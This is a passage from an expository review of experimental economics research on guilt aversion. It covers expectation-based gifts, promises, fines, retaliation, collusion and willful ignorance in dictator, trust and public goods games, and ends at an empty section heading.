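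Each experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect, but combining them gives a more informative estimate. The average correlation, with larger samples weighted more heavily, is about −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.13. This is consistent with a weak average effect of expectations but not a strong one. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that if Scandinavian students are guilt-averse at all, the effect is small.

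### People who like to surprise

The average response to others' expectations can also be near zero because people respond in opposite directions. In *Surprising Gifts*, Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015) proposed that some givers want to avoid disappointing the recipient, while others enjoy exceeding the recipient's expectations. They predicted that the second group, whom they called surprise-seeking, would give less as expectations rise.

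It may seem odd that surprise-seekers would not simply give more to keep the surprise the same size. The prediction depends on treating an expectation as a range of possible amounts. The recipient compares the gift with every amount they thought they might get, and is pleased to beat the lower ones and disappointed to miss the higher ones. Let H be the probability that the recipient had put on getting less than the gift. If a giver values a euro of pleasant surprise at σ and has a guilt sensitivity of θ, the emotional benefit of giving one more euro is

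σH + θ(1 − H).

When the recipient expects more, any given gift exceeds fewer of the amounts they had in mind, so H falls. This gives θ more weight and σ less. For a giver with a σ of 0.2 and a θ of 0.6, a fall in H from 80% to 40% raises the benefit of giving another euro from 0.28 to 0.44, and the giver becomes more generous. If the two values are reversed, the benefit falls from 0.52 to 0.36, and the giver becomes less generous.

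Khalmetski and colleagues tested whether people give more when more is expected of them in a Frankfurt classroom. They asked each of 191 dictators to divide €14 nineteen times, once for each guess the recipient might have made about the gift. The recipient's actual guess then determined which division counted. The correlation between the actual guesses and the gifts that counted was −0.017, similar to the result in Stockholm.

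In the full sets of answers, however, 54% of the dictators showed a statistically significant relationship between the guesses and their own gifts, compared with the roughly 4% that random choices would produce. About 38% of all dictators gave more as the guess rose, as if they were guilt-averse, and about 16% gave less, as if they were surprise-seeking.

Guilt-averse dictators were more than twice as common as surprise-seekers, so the two groups' responses only partly cancelled out. The guilt-averse dictators raised their gifts by an average of 58 cents for each extra euro the recipient expected, while surprise-seekers cut theirs by 53 cents. If we assume everyone else did not respond, the average dictator gave about 13 cents more per euro expected. When Khalmetski and colleagues re-paired the dictators and recipients at random 10,000 times, the correlation between gifts and expectations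 averaged 0.10. An experiment of this kind should therefore usually produce a weak positive relationship, which can easily go undetected in a sample of one or two hundred pairs.

The same dictators showed the false consensus effect. Before they learned their recipient's guess, they estimated the recipients' average guess. These estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the gifts they had chosen for a recipient with that guess. The difference between 0.44 and 0.10 roughly indicates how much self-reported beliefs can exaggerate the effect of expectations.

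In both experiments, dictators who learn that the experimenter has withheld information from recipients may wonder what else they aren't being told. Khalmetski and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which everyone knew who would learn what, and recipients decided whether to disclose their guesses. The main results held. Asking for nineteen gifts side by side may also prompt people to vary them, but *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* (Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval, 2023) cites a comparison by Charles Bellemare and colleagues in which this format gave similar results to asking for a single choice in a trust game.

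### Expectations that ask for too much

Some people may give less to those who expect more because they resent greed. In an experiment in Innsbruck, 108 dictators with €16 to divide chose a gift for every amount the recipient might expect. Average gifts rose until the recipient expected €8, half of the money, and fell beyond that point. The overall correlation between expectations and gifts was again close to zero. About 18% of the dictators gave more as expectations rose, 20% gave less, and another 20% gave more up to a point and then less. For half of this last group, gifts peaked when the recipient expected an equal split or an amount next to it.

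Attanasi and colleagues list other studies that found this inverted-U pattern, including one by Anastasia Danilov, Kiryl Khalmetski and Dirk Sliwka in 2021. Surprise-seeking cannot explain why one person's gifts would rise and then fall, because someone with a σ above θ should give steadily less as expectations rise. Resentment of excessive expectations fits the pattern better, although the Innsbruck experiment did not test the dictators' motives.

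Resentment does not explain everything, however. Khalmetski and colleagues' results held even when they excluded expectations above €7, half the money in their game. Someone who gives less to a recipient who expects €6 than to one who expects €2 is probably not punishing greed. Both motives seem to exist, and may well occur in the same experiment.

An expectation's legitimacy also depends on more than its size. Attanasi and colleagues cite two studies, from 2015 and 2020, in which second players in a trust game were more likely to act as if guilt-averse when they considered the first player's expectations legitimate. Effort may matter too. In *When do the expectations of others matter?*, Ghidoni and Ploner (2020) study guilt aversion alongside distributional justice, which they measure by whether rewards are proportional to effort. By that standard, someone who did a tenth of the work has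 a weak claim to half the money, even if they sincerely expect it.

These findings count against the simple guilt model, which gives every disappointed expectation the same weight, θ, even an expectation of exploiting the other player. In a more realistic model, θ would shrink, perhaps to zero, once the other person expects more than a fair share. This change would barely weaken the argument that guilt supports cooperation, because a player who expects mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma expects an equal outcome, and people seem most willing to meet that sort of expectation.

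### Reciprocity in the trust game

In a trust game, high expectations can also make the first player look less kind, because sending money in the hope of a large return is less generous than sending it expecting little back. A second player who wants to repay kindness should therefore return less to someone who expected more, while a guilt-averse player should return more. *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?* (Engler, Kerschbamer and Page, 2016) looked for both responses.

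One experiment changed expectations without disclosing anyone's guess. Both players started with 10 Australian dollars. If the first player sent $3, it became $15, but the second player could return some of it only if the game continued, which happened with a probability of 50%, 70% or 90%. A first player has less reason to expect money back if the game will probably stop. Guesses by impartial observers confirmed this. They implied an average return of $1.86 when the probability was 50% and $3.67 when it was 90%.

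The 70 players who moved second each chose for all three probabilities, and their choices hardly varied. If the game continued, they chose to return an average of $3.30 at the lowest probability and $3.60 at the other two. A statistical model that sorted the 51 players who were not simply selfish classed 46% as guilt-averse and 27% as reciprocal, but the labels mean little. Moving from the lowest to the highest probability raised the typical guilt-averse player's return by only about 30 cents and lowered the typical reciprocal player's by about a dollar. A separate analysis found no significant evidence that players differed in how they responded. Engler and colleagues concluded that opposing types probably do not explain the earlier null results.

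This is weaker evidence against guilt than it first appears. In an appendix, Engler and colleagues show that simple guilt, taken literally, predicts that nobody in this game will return anything. Suppose the game has a 50% chance of continuing, and the first player expects to get $10 back if it does. The first player then expects $5 on average. If the game continues, the second player can return just $5 without leaving the first player worse off than expected. But if the first player foresees this, the average expectation falls to $2.50, then to $1.25, and so on toward zero. The experiment could detect guilt only if people judged themselves by a less literal standard, such as what the first player hoped to get if the game continued.

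### Public goods games

Unlike the dictator games in Stockholm and Frankfurt, the game in *Public goods games and psychological utility* (Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi, 2016) was a true social dilemma. It was a two-player public goods game, which has the same basic structure as a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers gave 222 students in Qingdao, China, 20 tokens each. Each student guessed how much their partner would contribute. Then, in one version of the game, half the students chose how much to contribute for each guess their partner might have made about their contribution. In another version, all the students did this, and both partners knew it.

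The results were far more favorable to guilt aversion. Contributions correlated with the partner's guess at 0.47 in the first version and 0.43 in the second. About 74% of the informed students in the first version responded significantly to the guess. Among students who responded significantly, 95% contributed more when their partner expected more. In a separate experiment, each student saw one guess, and contributions again rose with what the partner expected. Dhami and colleagues argue that the earlier null results may be specific to dictator games.

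But in a public goods game, unlike a dictator game, a partner's guess is also a clue to how much the partner will contribute. Suppose Ann learns that Bob expects her to contribute 15 tokens. Because people tend to assume that others will act as they do, Bob is probably planning to contribute a lot too. Ann may then contribute 15 tokens because she wants to match him or would dislike coming out ahead, rather than because she would feel guilty about disappointing him. Disclosing Bob's guess removes the false consensus effect from Ann's beliefs, but the effect can still influence the results through Bob's beliefs.

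Dhami and colleagues say that a person who cares only about inequality should ignore a partner's beliefs, which would be true if those beliefs carried no information about what the partner was going to do. To separate guilt from aversion to inequality, an experimenter would have to tell Ann both what Bob expects and how much he has contributed. Dhami and colleagues' results show that expectations can raise contributions in a real social dilemma, but not how much of the increase comes from guilt. If people were largely matching what they thought their partner would contribute, that would explain the contrast with the trust games, where the first player has already sent the money and has nothing left to contribute.

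### Expectations of people with nothing at stake

In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's theory, people feel guilty only about disappointing someone whose payoff they affect. Attanasi and colleagues tested this with 288 students in Lyon, who played four games in groups of three. The first player started with €17, the second with €10 and the third with €3. The first player could give the second player €2.50, which came from either the first or the third player's money, depending on the game. The second player then chose whether to pass on all of it or keep €2 and pass on 50 cents. The amount passed on doubled and went to the first player in two of the games and to the third player in the other two.

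The second players chose whether to pass the money on for each possible level of expectation. Some responded to the first player's expectations and others to the third player's. The player whose expectations they considered could be the one who had supplied the money, the one who stood to receive it, both, or neither.

On average across the games, 57% of second players always kept the €2, and 5% always passed everything on. Another 26% switched from keeping to passing as the other person's expectations rose, and Attanasi and colleagues classed them as guilt-averse. Only 6% switched in the opposite direction. If people had chosen at random, the two kinds of switch would have been equally common, so the difference is good evidence that expectations mattered to some second players. The selfish majority is not very surprising, because those who passed the money on ended up with only the €10 they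 started with.

The share of guilt-averse players did not differ significantly with what the disappointed person had at stake. It was 21% and 24% in the two cases where that person was a bystander, who had neither supplied the money nor stood to receive any of it. Attanasi and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that second players used the bystander's expectations as a clue to those of the affected person. In a follow-up study with 150 more students, they told second players what the affected person really expected, and the shares in the same two cases were 26% and 28%.

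Vulnerability may matter even though the differences were not significant. Attanasi and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least several hundred participants to reliably detect differences as small as those they observed. Still, roughly a quarter of second players responded to the expectations of someone who could not lose anything from their choice.

Attanasi and colleagues conclude that guilt can arise in more situations than the theory allows. These players may instead have been following a norm. A bystander's belief that everyone would pass on the money suggests that doing so is normal, and a person might conform without feeling guilty toward the bystander. This interpretation fits better with Baumeister and colleagues' view that guilt arises from harm and threatened relationships, since the bystander is a stranger who loses nothing. The experiment classified people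 by their choices and did not measure their feelings during the game. People who described themselves as prone to guilt were more likely to pass on the money in only some of the games.

### Changing expectations through the odds

Battigalli, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2024), in *Guilt, Inequity, and Gender in a Dictator Game*, had 384 students in Rome play a dictator game in which chance first divided 40 tokens. The dictator started with either 24 tokens or all 40, and the recipient had the rest. The dictator could then keep that division or split the total equally. Recipients knew the odds of each starting division but not which one had occurred. The study used neither disclosed guesses nor lists of hypothetical expectations.

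Sharing cost a dictator 4 tokens when starting with 24, but 20 tokens when starting with 40. Recipients therefore expected more sharing when dictators were more likely to start with 24. They put the chance of sharing at 48% when the chance of starting with 24 was 75%, and at 35% when it was 25%. Dictators' beliefs about those expectations changed by nearly the same amount. Dictators knew how many tokens they had when they chose, so the odds of each starting amount no longer affected their payoffs. A dictator who was selfish, or who cared only about the final division, would have ignored those odds.

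Among dictators with all 40 tokens, 42% shared when recipients expected more and 35% when they expected less. Among dictators with 24 tokens, the figures were 46% and 41%. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and 0.13), and Battigalli and colleagues take the results to suggest that expectations do not play a significant role. But they treated the 12 laboratory sessions as the independent units in their tests, and with so few, a modest effect is hard to detect.

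If the differences are real, they are not trivial. Sharing rises by about 4 or 5 percentage points when dictators think recipients are 10 points more confident of sharing. That would be consistent with the weak positive relationship in Khalmetski and colleagues' re-paired data. It seems most likely that expectations do cause some people to cooperate, but that the early correlations greatly exaggerated the effect. In the Frankfurt, Innsbruck and Lyon experiments, between about a fifth and two-fifths of those deciding gave more as expectations rose. In Qingdao about 70% did, but some of them may have been matching what they thought their partner would contribute. Even people who responded to the expectations themselves may have been following a norm rather than avoiding guilt.

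## Promises, fines and punishment

People who can talk before a one-shot social dilemma cooperate much more often, even though a selfish player would break any promise that cost money to keep. Guilt about disappointing others could explain why. If Ann promises Bob that she will cooperate, Bob becomes more confident that she will. Ann knows this, so she expects to feel guiltier about defecting than she would have without the promise, which gives her a reason to keep it.

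### Messages in a trust game

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) looked for this effect in the die game from the previous section. If the first player goes in, the second either keeps $14 or takes $10 and rolls a die for the first player's benefit. The game resembles hiring someone whose effort the employer cannot observe.

Rolling is worth $10 on average to the first player. A first player who thinks the second will roll with probability τ therefore expects 10τ dollars, but gets nothing if the second player keeps the $14. For a second player with a guilt sensitivity of θ, keeping the money is worth 14 − 10θτ and rolling is worth 10, so rolling is at least as good if θτ is 0.4 or more. A second player with a θ of 0.7 would keep the money if they thought the first player's τ was 50%, but would roll if a promise raised it to 60%.

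Students in Santa Barbara, California, played the game either without messages (45 pairs) or after the second player had a chance to write the first player a note (42 pairs).

| | No messages | Notes from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player goes in | 56% | 74% |
| Second player rolls | 44% | 67% |
| Both happen | 20% | 50% |

When staying out paid each player $7 instead of $5, cooperation was rarer, but notes still raised the share of pairs in which both players cooperated from 8% to 31%. Notes from the first player to the second made no significant difference.

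Expectations also rose, as the guilt explanation predicts. With notes, first players' average estimate of the share of people who would roll rose from 41% to 59%, and second players' average guess about that estimate rose from 46% to 64%. A dislike of unequal payoffs cannot explain these results, because a note leaves the payoffs unchanged. A wish to repay kindness should have the opposite effect, because the first player's choice to go in is less generous when a promise has made it look safe.

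Across both versions of the game, 79% of second players whose notes promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who wrote something else or nothing. But the promisers' second-order beliefs were only 8 points higher on average. In Charness and Dufwenberg's regression on part of their data, each extra point of belief raised the chance of rolling by at most about one percentage point. On that estimate, beliefs would account for no more than a fifth of the gap in behavior. The questions may have missed part of a promise's effect on beliefs, because they asked about first players in general and not about the one who had read the note. People who intended to roll may also have been more willing to promise. Still, something other than second-order beliefs could explain much of the gap.

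### Breaking one's word

People may dislike breaking their word, whatever others expect of them. If so, making a promise adds a fixed guilt cost, γ, to breaking it, and any γ above $4 would make the promiser roll. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, calls this the commitment-based explanation and contrasts it with the expectation-based one. Both are compatible with guilt, but they differ on whether people feel guilty for breaking their word or for disappointing someone.

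Charness and Dufwenberg argued against a fixed dislike of lying as the explanation, partly because second players rolled more often when they thought first players expected it. The false-consensus objection also applies here, since someone who plans to keep a promise may assume that others expect it. Their follow-up, *Broken Promises* (2008), offers different evidence. It replaced free-form notes with a ready-made promise that players could choose whether to send, and players then behaved much as they did without any messages. If people cared only about keeping their word, a ready-made promise should bind them as firmly as a handwritten one. The results mainly supported guilt about expectations, with some support for a dislike of lying.

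Vanberg separated the two explanations by switching partners. In Jena, 192 students chatted in pairs, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then made one member of each pair the dictator, who faced the same choice as the second player in the die game, with payoffs in euros. Before choosing, half of the dictators got a new recipient. These dictators knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier chat, but recipients did not know whether their partner had changed. A recipient who had received a promise therefore had the same expectations whether or not the dictator had made it.

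These are the results for dictators who had promised to roll, with second-order beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dictator's recipient | Second-order belief | Rolled |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner, who received the dictator's promise | 0.80 | 73% |
| New partner, with a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| New partner, with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Dictators were 19 percentage points more likely to keep their own promise than someone else's, although their beliefs about what the recipient expected hardly differed. When they faced a new partner, it made almost no difference whether that person expected them to roll. This is strong evidence that people's own promises affect them directly, but weaker evidence that expectations don't matter, because someone else had raised the new partner's expectations. Dictators may care only about expectations they raised themselves.

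### Varying expectations without changing partners

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, kept each promiser with the same recipient and changed expectations in another way. Their 280 students in Los Angeles played a game in which the dictator could send a message and the recipient then decided whether to stay in. Giving the recipient the full $12 cost the dictator $4, and dictators could also give a quarter, half or three-quarters of it. A random device determined whether the dictator could pay anything at all. A "reliable" device allowed payment five times out of six, and an "unreliable" one only one time out of six. Both players learned which device they had, but only the dictator knew, when choosing, whether payment was possible.

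A recipient who fully trusted a promise of $12 would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. Dictators chose an amount to give for each device, assuming they could pay. They had made the same promise and faced the same costs in both cases, so a fixed dislike of breaking their word would lead them to give the same amount.

Dictators who had made a promise gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a highly significant difference. Those who had not made a promise gave similar amounts with both. Ederer and Stremitzer call this conditional guilt aversion, meaning that people respond to others' expectations only if their own promise supports those expectations. This would explain why Vanberg's dictators ignored promises that other people had made, and why Engler and colleagues found hardly any response when they changed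 the odds in a similar way but without promises.

The effect is small, at 60 cents, but recipients were skeptical even after a promise, so expectations changed by much less than the $8 that full trust would imply. Asking for both choices together may have encouraged people to make them different, although Ederer and Stremitzer cite another experiment that avoided this and got similar results. Their design also cannot show that promising makes people more sensitive to expectations, because already sensitive people may be more likely to promise. It cannot measure how much a promise binds people apart from expectations either, because nobody changed partners.

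Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied both promises and expectations. They repeated Vanberg's experiment with 192 students in Rome but told everyone that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. Recipients who had received a promise were more confident when a switch was unlikely, and dictators anticipated this. Among dictators who had promised and kept their partner, the average second-order belief was 0.80 when a switch was unlikely and 0.65 when it was likely. Yet these dictators kept their promises 51% of the time when a switch was unlikely and 58% when it was likely, which doesn't support the expectation-based explanation.

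Support for commitment was mixed. When a switch was likely, dictators who had made a promise honored their own 58% of the time and other people's only 28%. When a switch was unlikely, they did so 51% and 47% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Expectations did seem to matter to dictators with new partners, who honored someone else's promise more often when the recipient had reason to be confident (47% against 28%). This is the reverse of conditional guilt aversion. But the experiment had only six independent sessions, and some of these percentages are based on about 50 decisions, so the pattern may not be reliable.

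The commitment may depend partly on having told someone else. A later paper, *Why do people keep their promises? A further investigation*, distinguishes a wish to act consistently with one's words, even if nobody else knows them, from motives that depend on having communicated. In an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters that Ederer and Stremitzer describe, people were more trustworthy if their message reached the other player, whether or not it contained a promise. Overall, there is better evidence that people feel bound by what they have told a particular person than that they keep promises because of what that person expects.

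### Guilt after breaking an agreement

The guilt ratings that Miettinen and Suetens collected suggest that guilt over breaking a promise depends on the circumstances. If breaking a promise always caused guilt, an exchange of promises could rule out mutual defection, just as a large enough fixed cost for every defection does.

In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid €10 each and mutual defection paid €6 each, while defecting on a cooperator paid €16 and left the cooperator with €4. Two players had an agreement if both had sent the message in favor of cooperating. Before defectors learned what their partner had done, their median guilt rating was 2 out of 6 if they had broken an agreement and 0 if they had not. Among agreement-breakers who then learned that their partner had also defected, the median was 0.

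Mutual defection remains an equilibrium after an agreement, because a player who expects the other to break it has little guilt to fear. Agreements may still help by making players more optimistic about their partners. In the experiment, about 71% of players with an agreement believed both that their partner would cooperate and that their partner expected them to cooperate, compared with 24% of those without one. Cooperation rates were 59% with an agreement and 26% without. Some of this difference probably arises because people who choose to send a cooperative message are already more inclined to cooperate. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the agreement from that of the expectations that came with it.

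### When a fine weakens guilt

In three of Miettinen and Suetens's four groups, anyone who defected on a cooperator had to pay that person a fine of 20 cents or €1. Defecting on a cooperator gained €6, so the fine was too small to deter a selfish player. But it seemed to reduce guilt, as players who had exploited a cooperator reported significantly less guilt in the groups with a fine.

An external penalty might have this effect for at least two reasons. Defectors may feel that paying the victim settles part of what they owe. A fine may also make defection look less like a wrong and more like something people are free to buy. Economists call this crowding out. The best-known example comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of Israeli day-care centers, where more parents picked up their children late after the centers started fining them for it.

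Small fines are risky because they can crowd out guilt. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting on a cooperator gains 2 points, guilt alone is enough to deter a player with a γ of 2.5. If a fine of 0.3 points reduced their γ to 1.5, guilt and the fine together would subtract only 1.8 points from the gain, and the player would defect. A fine of more than 2 points would deter them even if it removed their guilt.

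In Jena, however, the fine did not reduce cooperation, which was 52% with a fine and 45% without one. The evidence on guilt is also thin. It comes from 30 players who exploited a cooperator. Among the 15 who had expected their partner to defect, the effect of the fine was no longer significant.

### Guilt and retaliation

Victims sometimes punish defectors themselves, and whether this works depends partly on how the defector reacts. In *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, Hopfensitz and Reuben (2009) had students in Amsterdam play a trust game in which the first player could send 50 points, which became 300. The second player then returned 150, 50 or nothing. The first player could then punish the second, spending 1 point for every 4 removed. A punished second player could retaliate at the same rate, and the two could continue in turns until one stopped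 or ran out of points. Everyone played twice, with a different partner each time.

The threat of punishment raised the average amount second players returned in the first game to 109 points, compared with 36 in a small group that played without punishment. First players punished about two-thirds of those who returned less than 150. But eight of the 20 second players who could retaliate did so, even though nearly all of them had behaved selfishly. Retaliation raised the average cost of removing a point from 0.25 to 0.40 points.

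Second players rated their emotions after learning of their punishment and before deciding how to respond. Those who felt guilty retaliated 15% of the time, compared with 65% for those who felt no guilt. Anger alone did not predict retaliation, but anger and guilt considered together did. Everyone who felt angry but not guilty retaliated, and no one who felt both did. Based on the reported rates, this comparison includes only about nine people.

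Guilt may also have changed how punished second players behaved in their second game. Those who felt guilty returned 50 points more, and those who did not returned 9 points less, although this difference was not significant. Hopfensitz and Reuben measured guilt but did not induce it, so people who feel guilty may be less vindictive in general. Shame ratings gave very similar results, so it is not clear which emotion kept people from retaliating.

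Punishment itself did not seem to affect guilt. Among second players who returned less than 150 points, those who were punished felt about as guilty as those who were not. The Jena result was different, perhaps because players there knew beforehand what they would pay for defecting and the money went to the victim, whereas the Amsterdam punishments only destroyed points. Hopfensitz and Reuben estimate that retaliation would have been about 70% more frequent if the players who felt guilty had behaved like the others. If guilt does restrain retaliation, it reduces what punishers lose by imposing penalties.

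### Guilt between colluding firms

Cooperation in a social dilemma benefits the players but can harm everyone else. Two firms that keep their prices high face such a dilemma, since each could gain by undercutting the other. *Emotions matter for policy-making* (Ferrario and Manzoni, 2022) models tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without a formal agreement, and assumes that the firms' owners feel simple guilt toward each other.

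Suppose each firm earns €1 million a year from colluding. A firm that charges slightly less than its rival takes the whole €2 million for one year, after which a price war reduces both firms' profits to zero. Undercutting also deprives the rival of the €1 million it expected, so guilt reduces the value of that year's profit to 2 − θ. Let δ be the value to a firm of a euro next year relative to a euro now. Collusion lasts if

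δ ≥ (1 − θ)/(2 − θ).

Without guilt, δ must be at least 1/2 for firms to collude. With a θ of 0.5, δ only has to be at least 1/3, and if θ is 1 or more, firms will collude however little they care about the future. If firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, a θ of 0.5 lowers the threshold more, from about 0.53 to 0.22.

Guilt also makes fines less effective. Suppose δ is 0.8 and a regulator fines colluding firms at random. If the firms feel no guilt, the expected fine (its size multiplied by the chance of paying it) must be at least 75% of each firm's yearly profit from colluding to break up the collusion. If θ is 0.5, it must be at least 87.5%. Unlike in Jena, the fine does not weaken guilt here. Guilt makes betraying the other firm less attractive, so the regulator needs a larger fine to stop the firms from colluding. For the same reason, a regulator would have to offer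 larger rewards to firms or employees who report collusion.

These are theoretical results, and nobody knows whether company owners feel this way about their competitors. The model also leaves out any guilt they might feel toward their customers. An owner who felt bad about overcharging people would have a reason to lower prices, so guilt might help end the collusion.

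## Guilt when nobody is watching

Players in an anonymous game that ends after one choice cannot retaliate, but they may still care how they look. Someone in a trust game might return money because the partner would otherwise think badly of them, or because the experimenter can see the choice. If guilt alone can deter people from doing harm, at least some should refrain even when nobody could blame them.

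To distinguish guilt from fear of disapproval, researchers separately vary what people know about the harm they cause and who can see them cause it. People can't feel very guilty about harm they don't know of, so if guilt matters, they should be more selfish when they can avoid finding out. If they mainly fear disapproval, an audience should make them more generous.

### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, designed the standard experiment on avoiding such knowledge. It is a dictator game with two options. Option A always pays the dictator $6 and option B always pays $5, but what the recipient gets depends on which of two equally likely versions they are playing:

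| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | Dictator $6, recipient $1 | Dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| **Option B** | Dictator $5, recipient $5 | Dictator $5, recipient $1 |

In a dictator game, some dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's. Others saw only their own payoffs, but could click a button to see the recipient's for free. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of later work with the same design, reports that 44% of this second group chose without clicking. Dictators were significantly less generous when they could stay ignorant.

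Researchers call this willful ignorance, meaning that people deliberately avoid learning how their actions affect others. It gives a dictator who hasn't clicked a good excuse not to give up a dollar for option B, because both options give the recipient $3 on average. But a dictator who would choose B if told about the conflict should want to click, since clicking costs nothing and shows when B would help.

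The simplest guilt models cannot explain why such a person would prefer not to know. Suppose a dictator suffers a guilt cost, γ, of $3 after taking option A and leaving the recipient with $1. If they know that interests conflict, A is worth $3 to them and B is worth $5, so they choose B. If they click, they get $5 half the time and $6 the other half, or $5.50 on average. If they take A without clicking, they get $6 minus their guilt about possible harm. If that guilt is proportional to the chance of harm, it costs them $1.50 and leaves them with $4.50, so they should click. The same is true whenever γ is above $1, which is also when a dictator who knows that interests conflict chooses B.

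Staying ignorant is therefore worthwhile for this person only if possible harm causes less than 50 cents of guilt, compared with $3 for certain harm. Simple guilt does not solve the puzzle, because it depends on the recipient's disappointment, whether or not the dictator learns of it. Guilt has to depend on what the dictator knows, which means people can avoid much of it without giving up any money.

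### How much of the ignorance is deliberate

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article about the analysis, reports that 55% of people made the altruistic choice when they had full information, compared with 39% when they could avoid it. Grossman and Hua, however, found rates of ignorance ranging from 16% to 73% in 14 published studies.

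Altruism could have fallen even if nobody was avoiding guilt, because participants who overlooked the button would also have taken the option that paid them more. Some probably did overlook it. In a 2014 experiment by Zachary Grossman, far fewer participants remained ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to see the information, and fewer still did when they would see it unless they opted out.

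Vu and colleagues found that people who asked for the information were 7 percentage points more likely to be altruistic than people who received it automatically. This counts against pure inattention, which would leave the two groups alike. But purely selfish people, who feel no guilt to avoid, also have no reason to ask for it, since they will take the larger payoff whatever they learn.

The article's figures allow a rough estimate of how many people the excuse affects. About 60% of participants asked for the information, and 64% of those were altruistic, which accounts for nearly all of the 39% who made the altruistic choice overall. If those who asked would have done the same when simply told, then about 17 of every 40 people who stayed ignorant would have been altruistic with full information, and the other 23 would have been selfish anyway.

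The best evidence that some of those 17 wanted an excuse comes from experiments that varied whether ignorance provided one. Grossman and Hua report that participants who were uninformed by default readily chose to become informed when ignorance no longer excused a selfish choice. In some studies, people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money, which is hard to explain as laziness.

People also seem to want the excuse partly for themselves. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the original findings under double-blind conditions, where the experimenter could not link choices to particular people. Someone who cared only about other people's opinions would have little use for an excuse when choices are anonymous.

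Willful ignorance also limits what making people feel guiltier can achieve. In the example above, a dictator with a γ of zero gains nothing by staying ignorant, while one with a γ above $1 gains up to 50 cents. In *Combatting Willful Ignorance*, Vu suggests that strongly moralistic appeals may threaten people's self-image and so encourage them to stay ignorant, though this idea still needs systematic testing. Vu prefers making the ethical option the default.

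### An experiment in 20 countries

Molho, Soraperra, Schulz and Shalvi (2025), in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, varied what participants knew and how visible their choices were. They recruited 7,978 people, about 400 per country, in places including Kenya, Japan, Colombia and the Netherlands. Participants chose between two ways of dividing real money with a stranger. The selfish option paid the chooser slightly more and the stranger less than the prosocial option, which paid both equally.

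The experiment had three conditions:

| Condition | What participants knew about the stranger's payoff | Who could see their choice | Prosocial choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Nothing, unless they asked | No other participants | 41% |
| Full information, private | Everything | No other participants | 60% |
| Full information, public | Everything | All participants, online | Almost the same as in private |

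*Does guilt encourage us to be more generous?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, notes that participants in the hidden condition could have had the information for free. Yet prosocial choices were 19 percentage points rarer there than with full information, which suggests that nearly a third of the people who would have acted prosocially when fully informed did not do so when they could avoid the information. The effect appeared in all 20 countries, although its size varied.

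Dolan (2025), in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, reports that the difference in generosity between the public and private conditions fell within the range the researchers had defined as negligible. Publicity slightly raised generosity in some countries and slightly lowered it in others. Molho told Dolan that the team had expected publicity to clearly increase generosity.

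Participants also answered a questionnaire about how guilty and how ashamed they would feel after offenses such as lying, damaging property or committing fraud. The researchers had registered four predictions in a 2023 protocol, *Guilt- and Shame-Driven Prosociality Across Societies*. They expected information to affect guilt-prone individuals and societies more, and visibility to affect shame-prone individuals and societies more. The results supported only the prediction about guilt-prone individuals. This is evidence against the old idea that guilt guides behavior in some cultures and shame in others, at least for generosity to strangers.

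The 60% rate in private is good evidence that many people will give up money to avoid harming a stranger who cannot retaliate, but weaker evidence that guilt is the reason. Telling people about a harm also lets them act on sympathy or a dislike of unequal outcomes, since they must know which option helps the stranger to choose it deliberately. The link with guilt-proneness makes guilt more plausible, but guilt-prone people may also be more sympathetic. The questionnaire score also measured guilt relative to shame, so a high score could reflect weak shame rather than strong guilt.

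The game also differs from a mutual dilemma, though less than the ordinary dictator game does. With Dana and colleagues' payoffs, a selfish choice gains the dictator $1 and costs the recipient $4, much as defecting on a cooperator hurts the cooperator more than it helps the defector. But the dictator need not worry about being the only one to cooperate. The 60% figure therefore suggests how many people would cooperate with a partner who was sure to do the same, when it costs them little. In a prisoner's dilemma, some of the same people would defect out of distrust.

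### Who counts as an audience

Visibility may have had a negligible effect in the 20-country study because other participants saw choices under pseudonyms, so the chooser had no reputation to lose. Molho acknowledges this in a research briefing, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, which suggests that people may care much more about an audience that can track their behavior and act on it later. A selfish choice in front of colleagues or neighbors could have real consequences.

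Being observed has a small average effect on prosocial behavior. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observed and behaving prosocially, so observation would account for about 2% of the variation in behavior. The effect was stronger in laboratories than in the field or online, and stronger when decisions had real consequences.

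Physically present observers do not always increase cooperation either. In *Green when seen?*, Lange, Brick and Dewitte (2020) had participants choose repeatedly between finishing a laboratory session sooner and wasting less electricity on a bank of LED lights. They found no support for the idea that observers make people conserve more. Wasting electricity harms nobody in particular, though, so this may be a poor test of how people behave in front of someone they could hurt.

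### Being found out by one's partner

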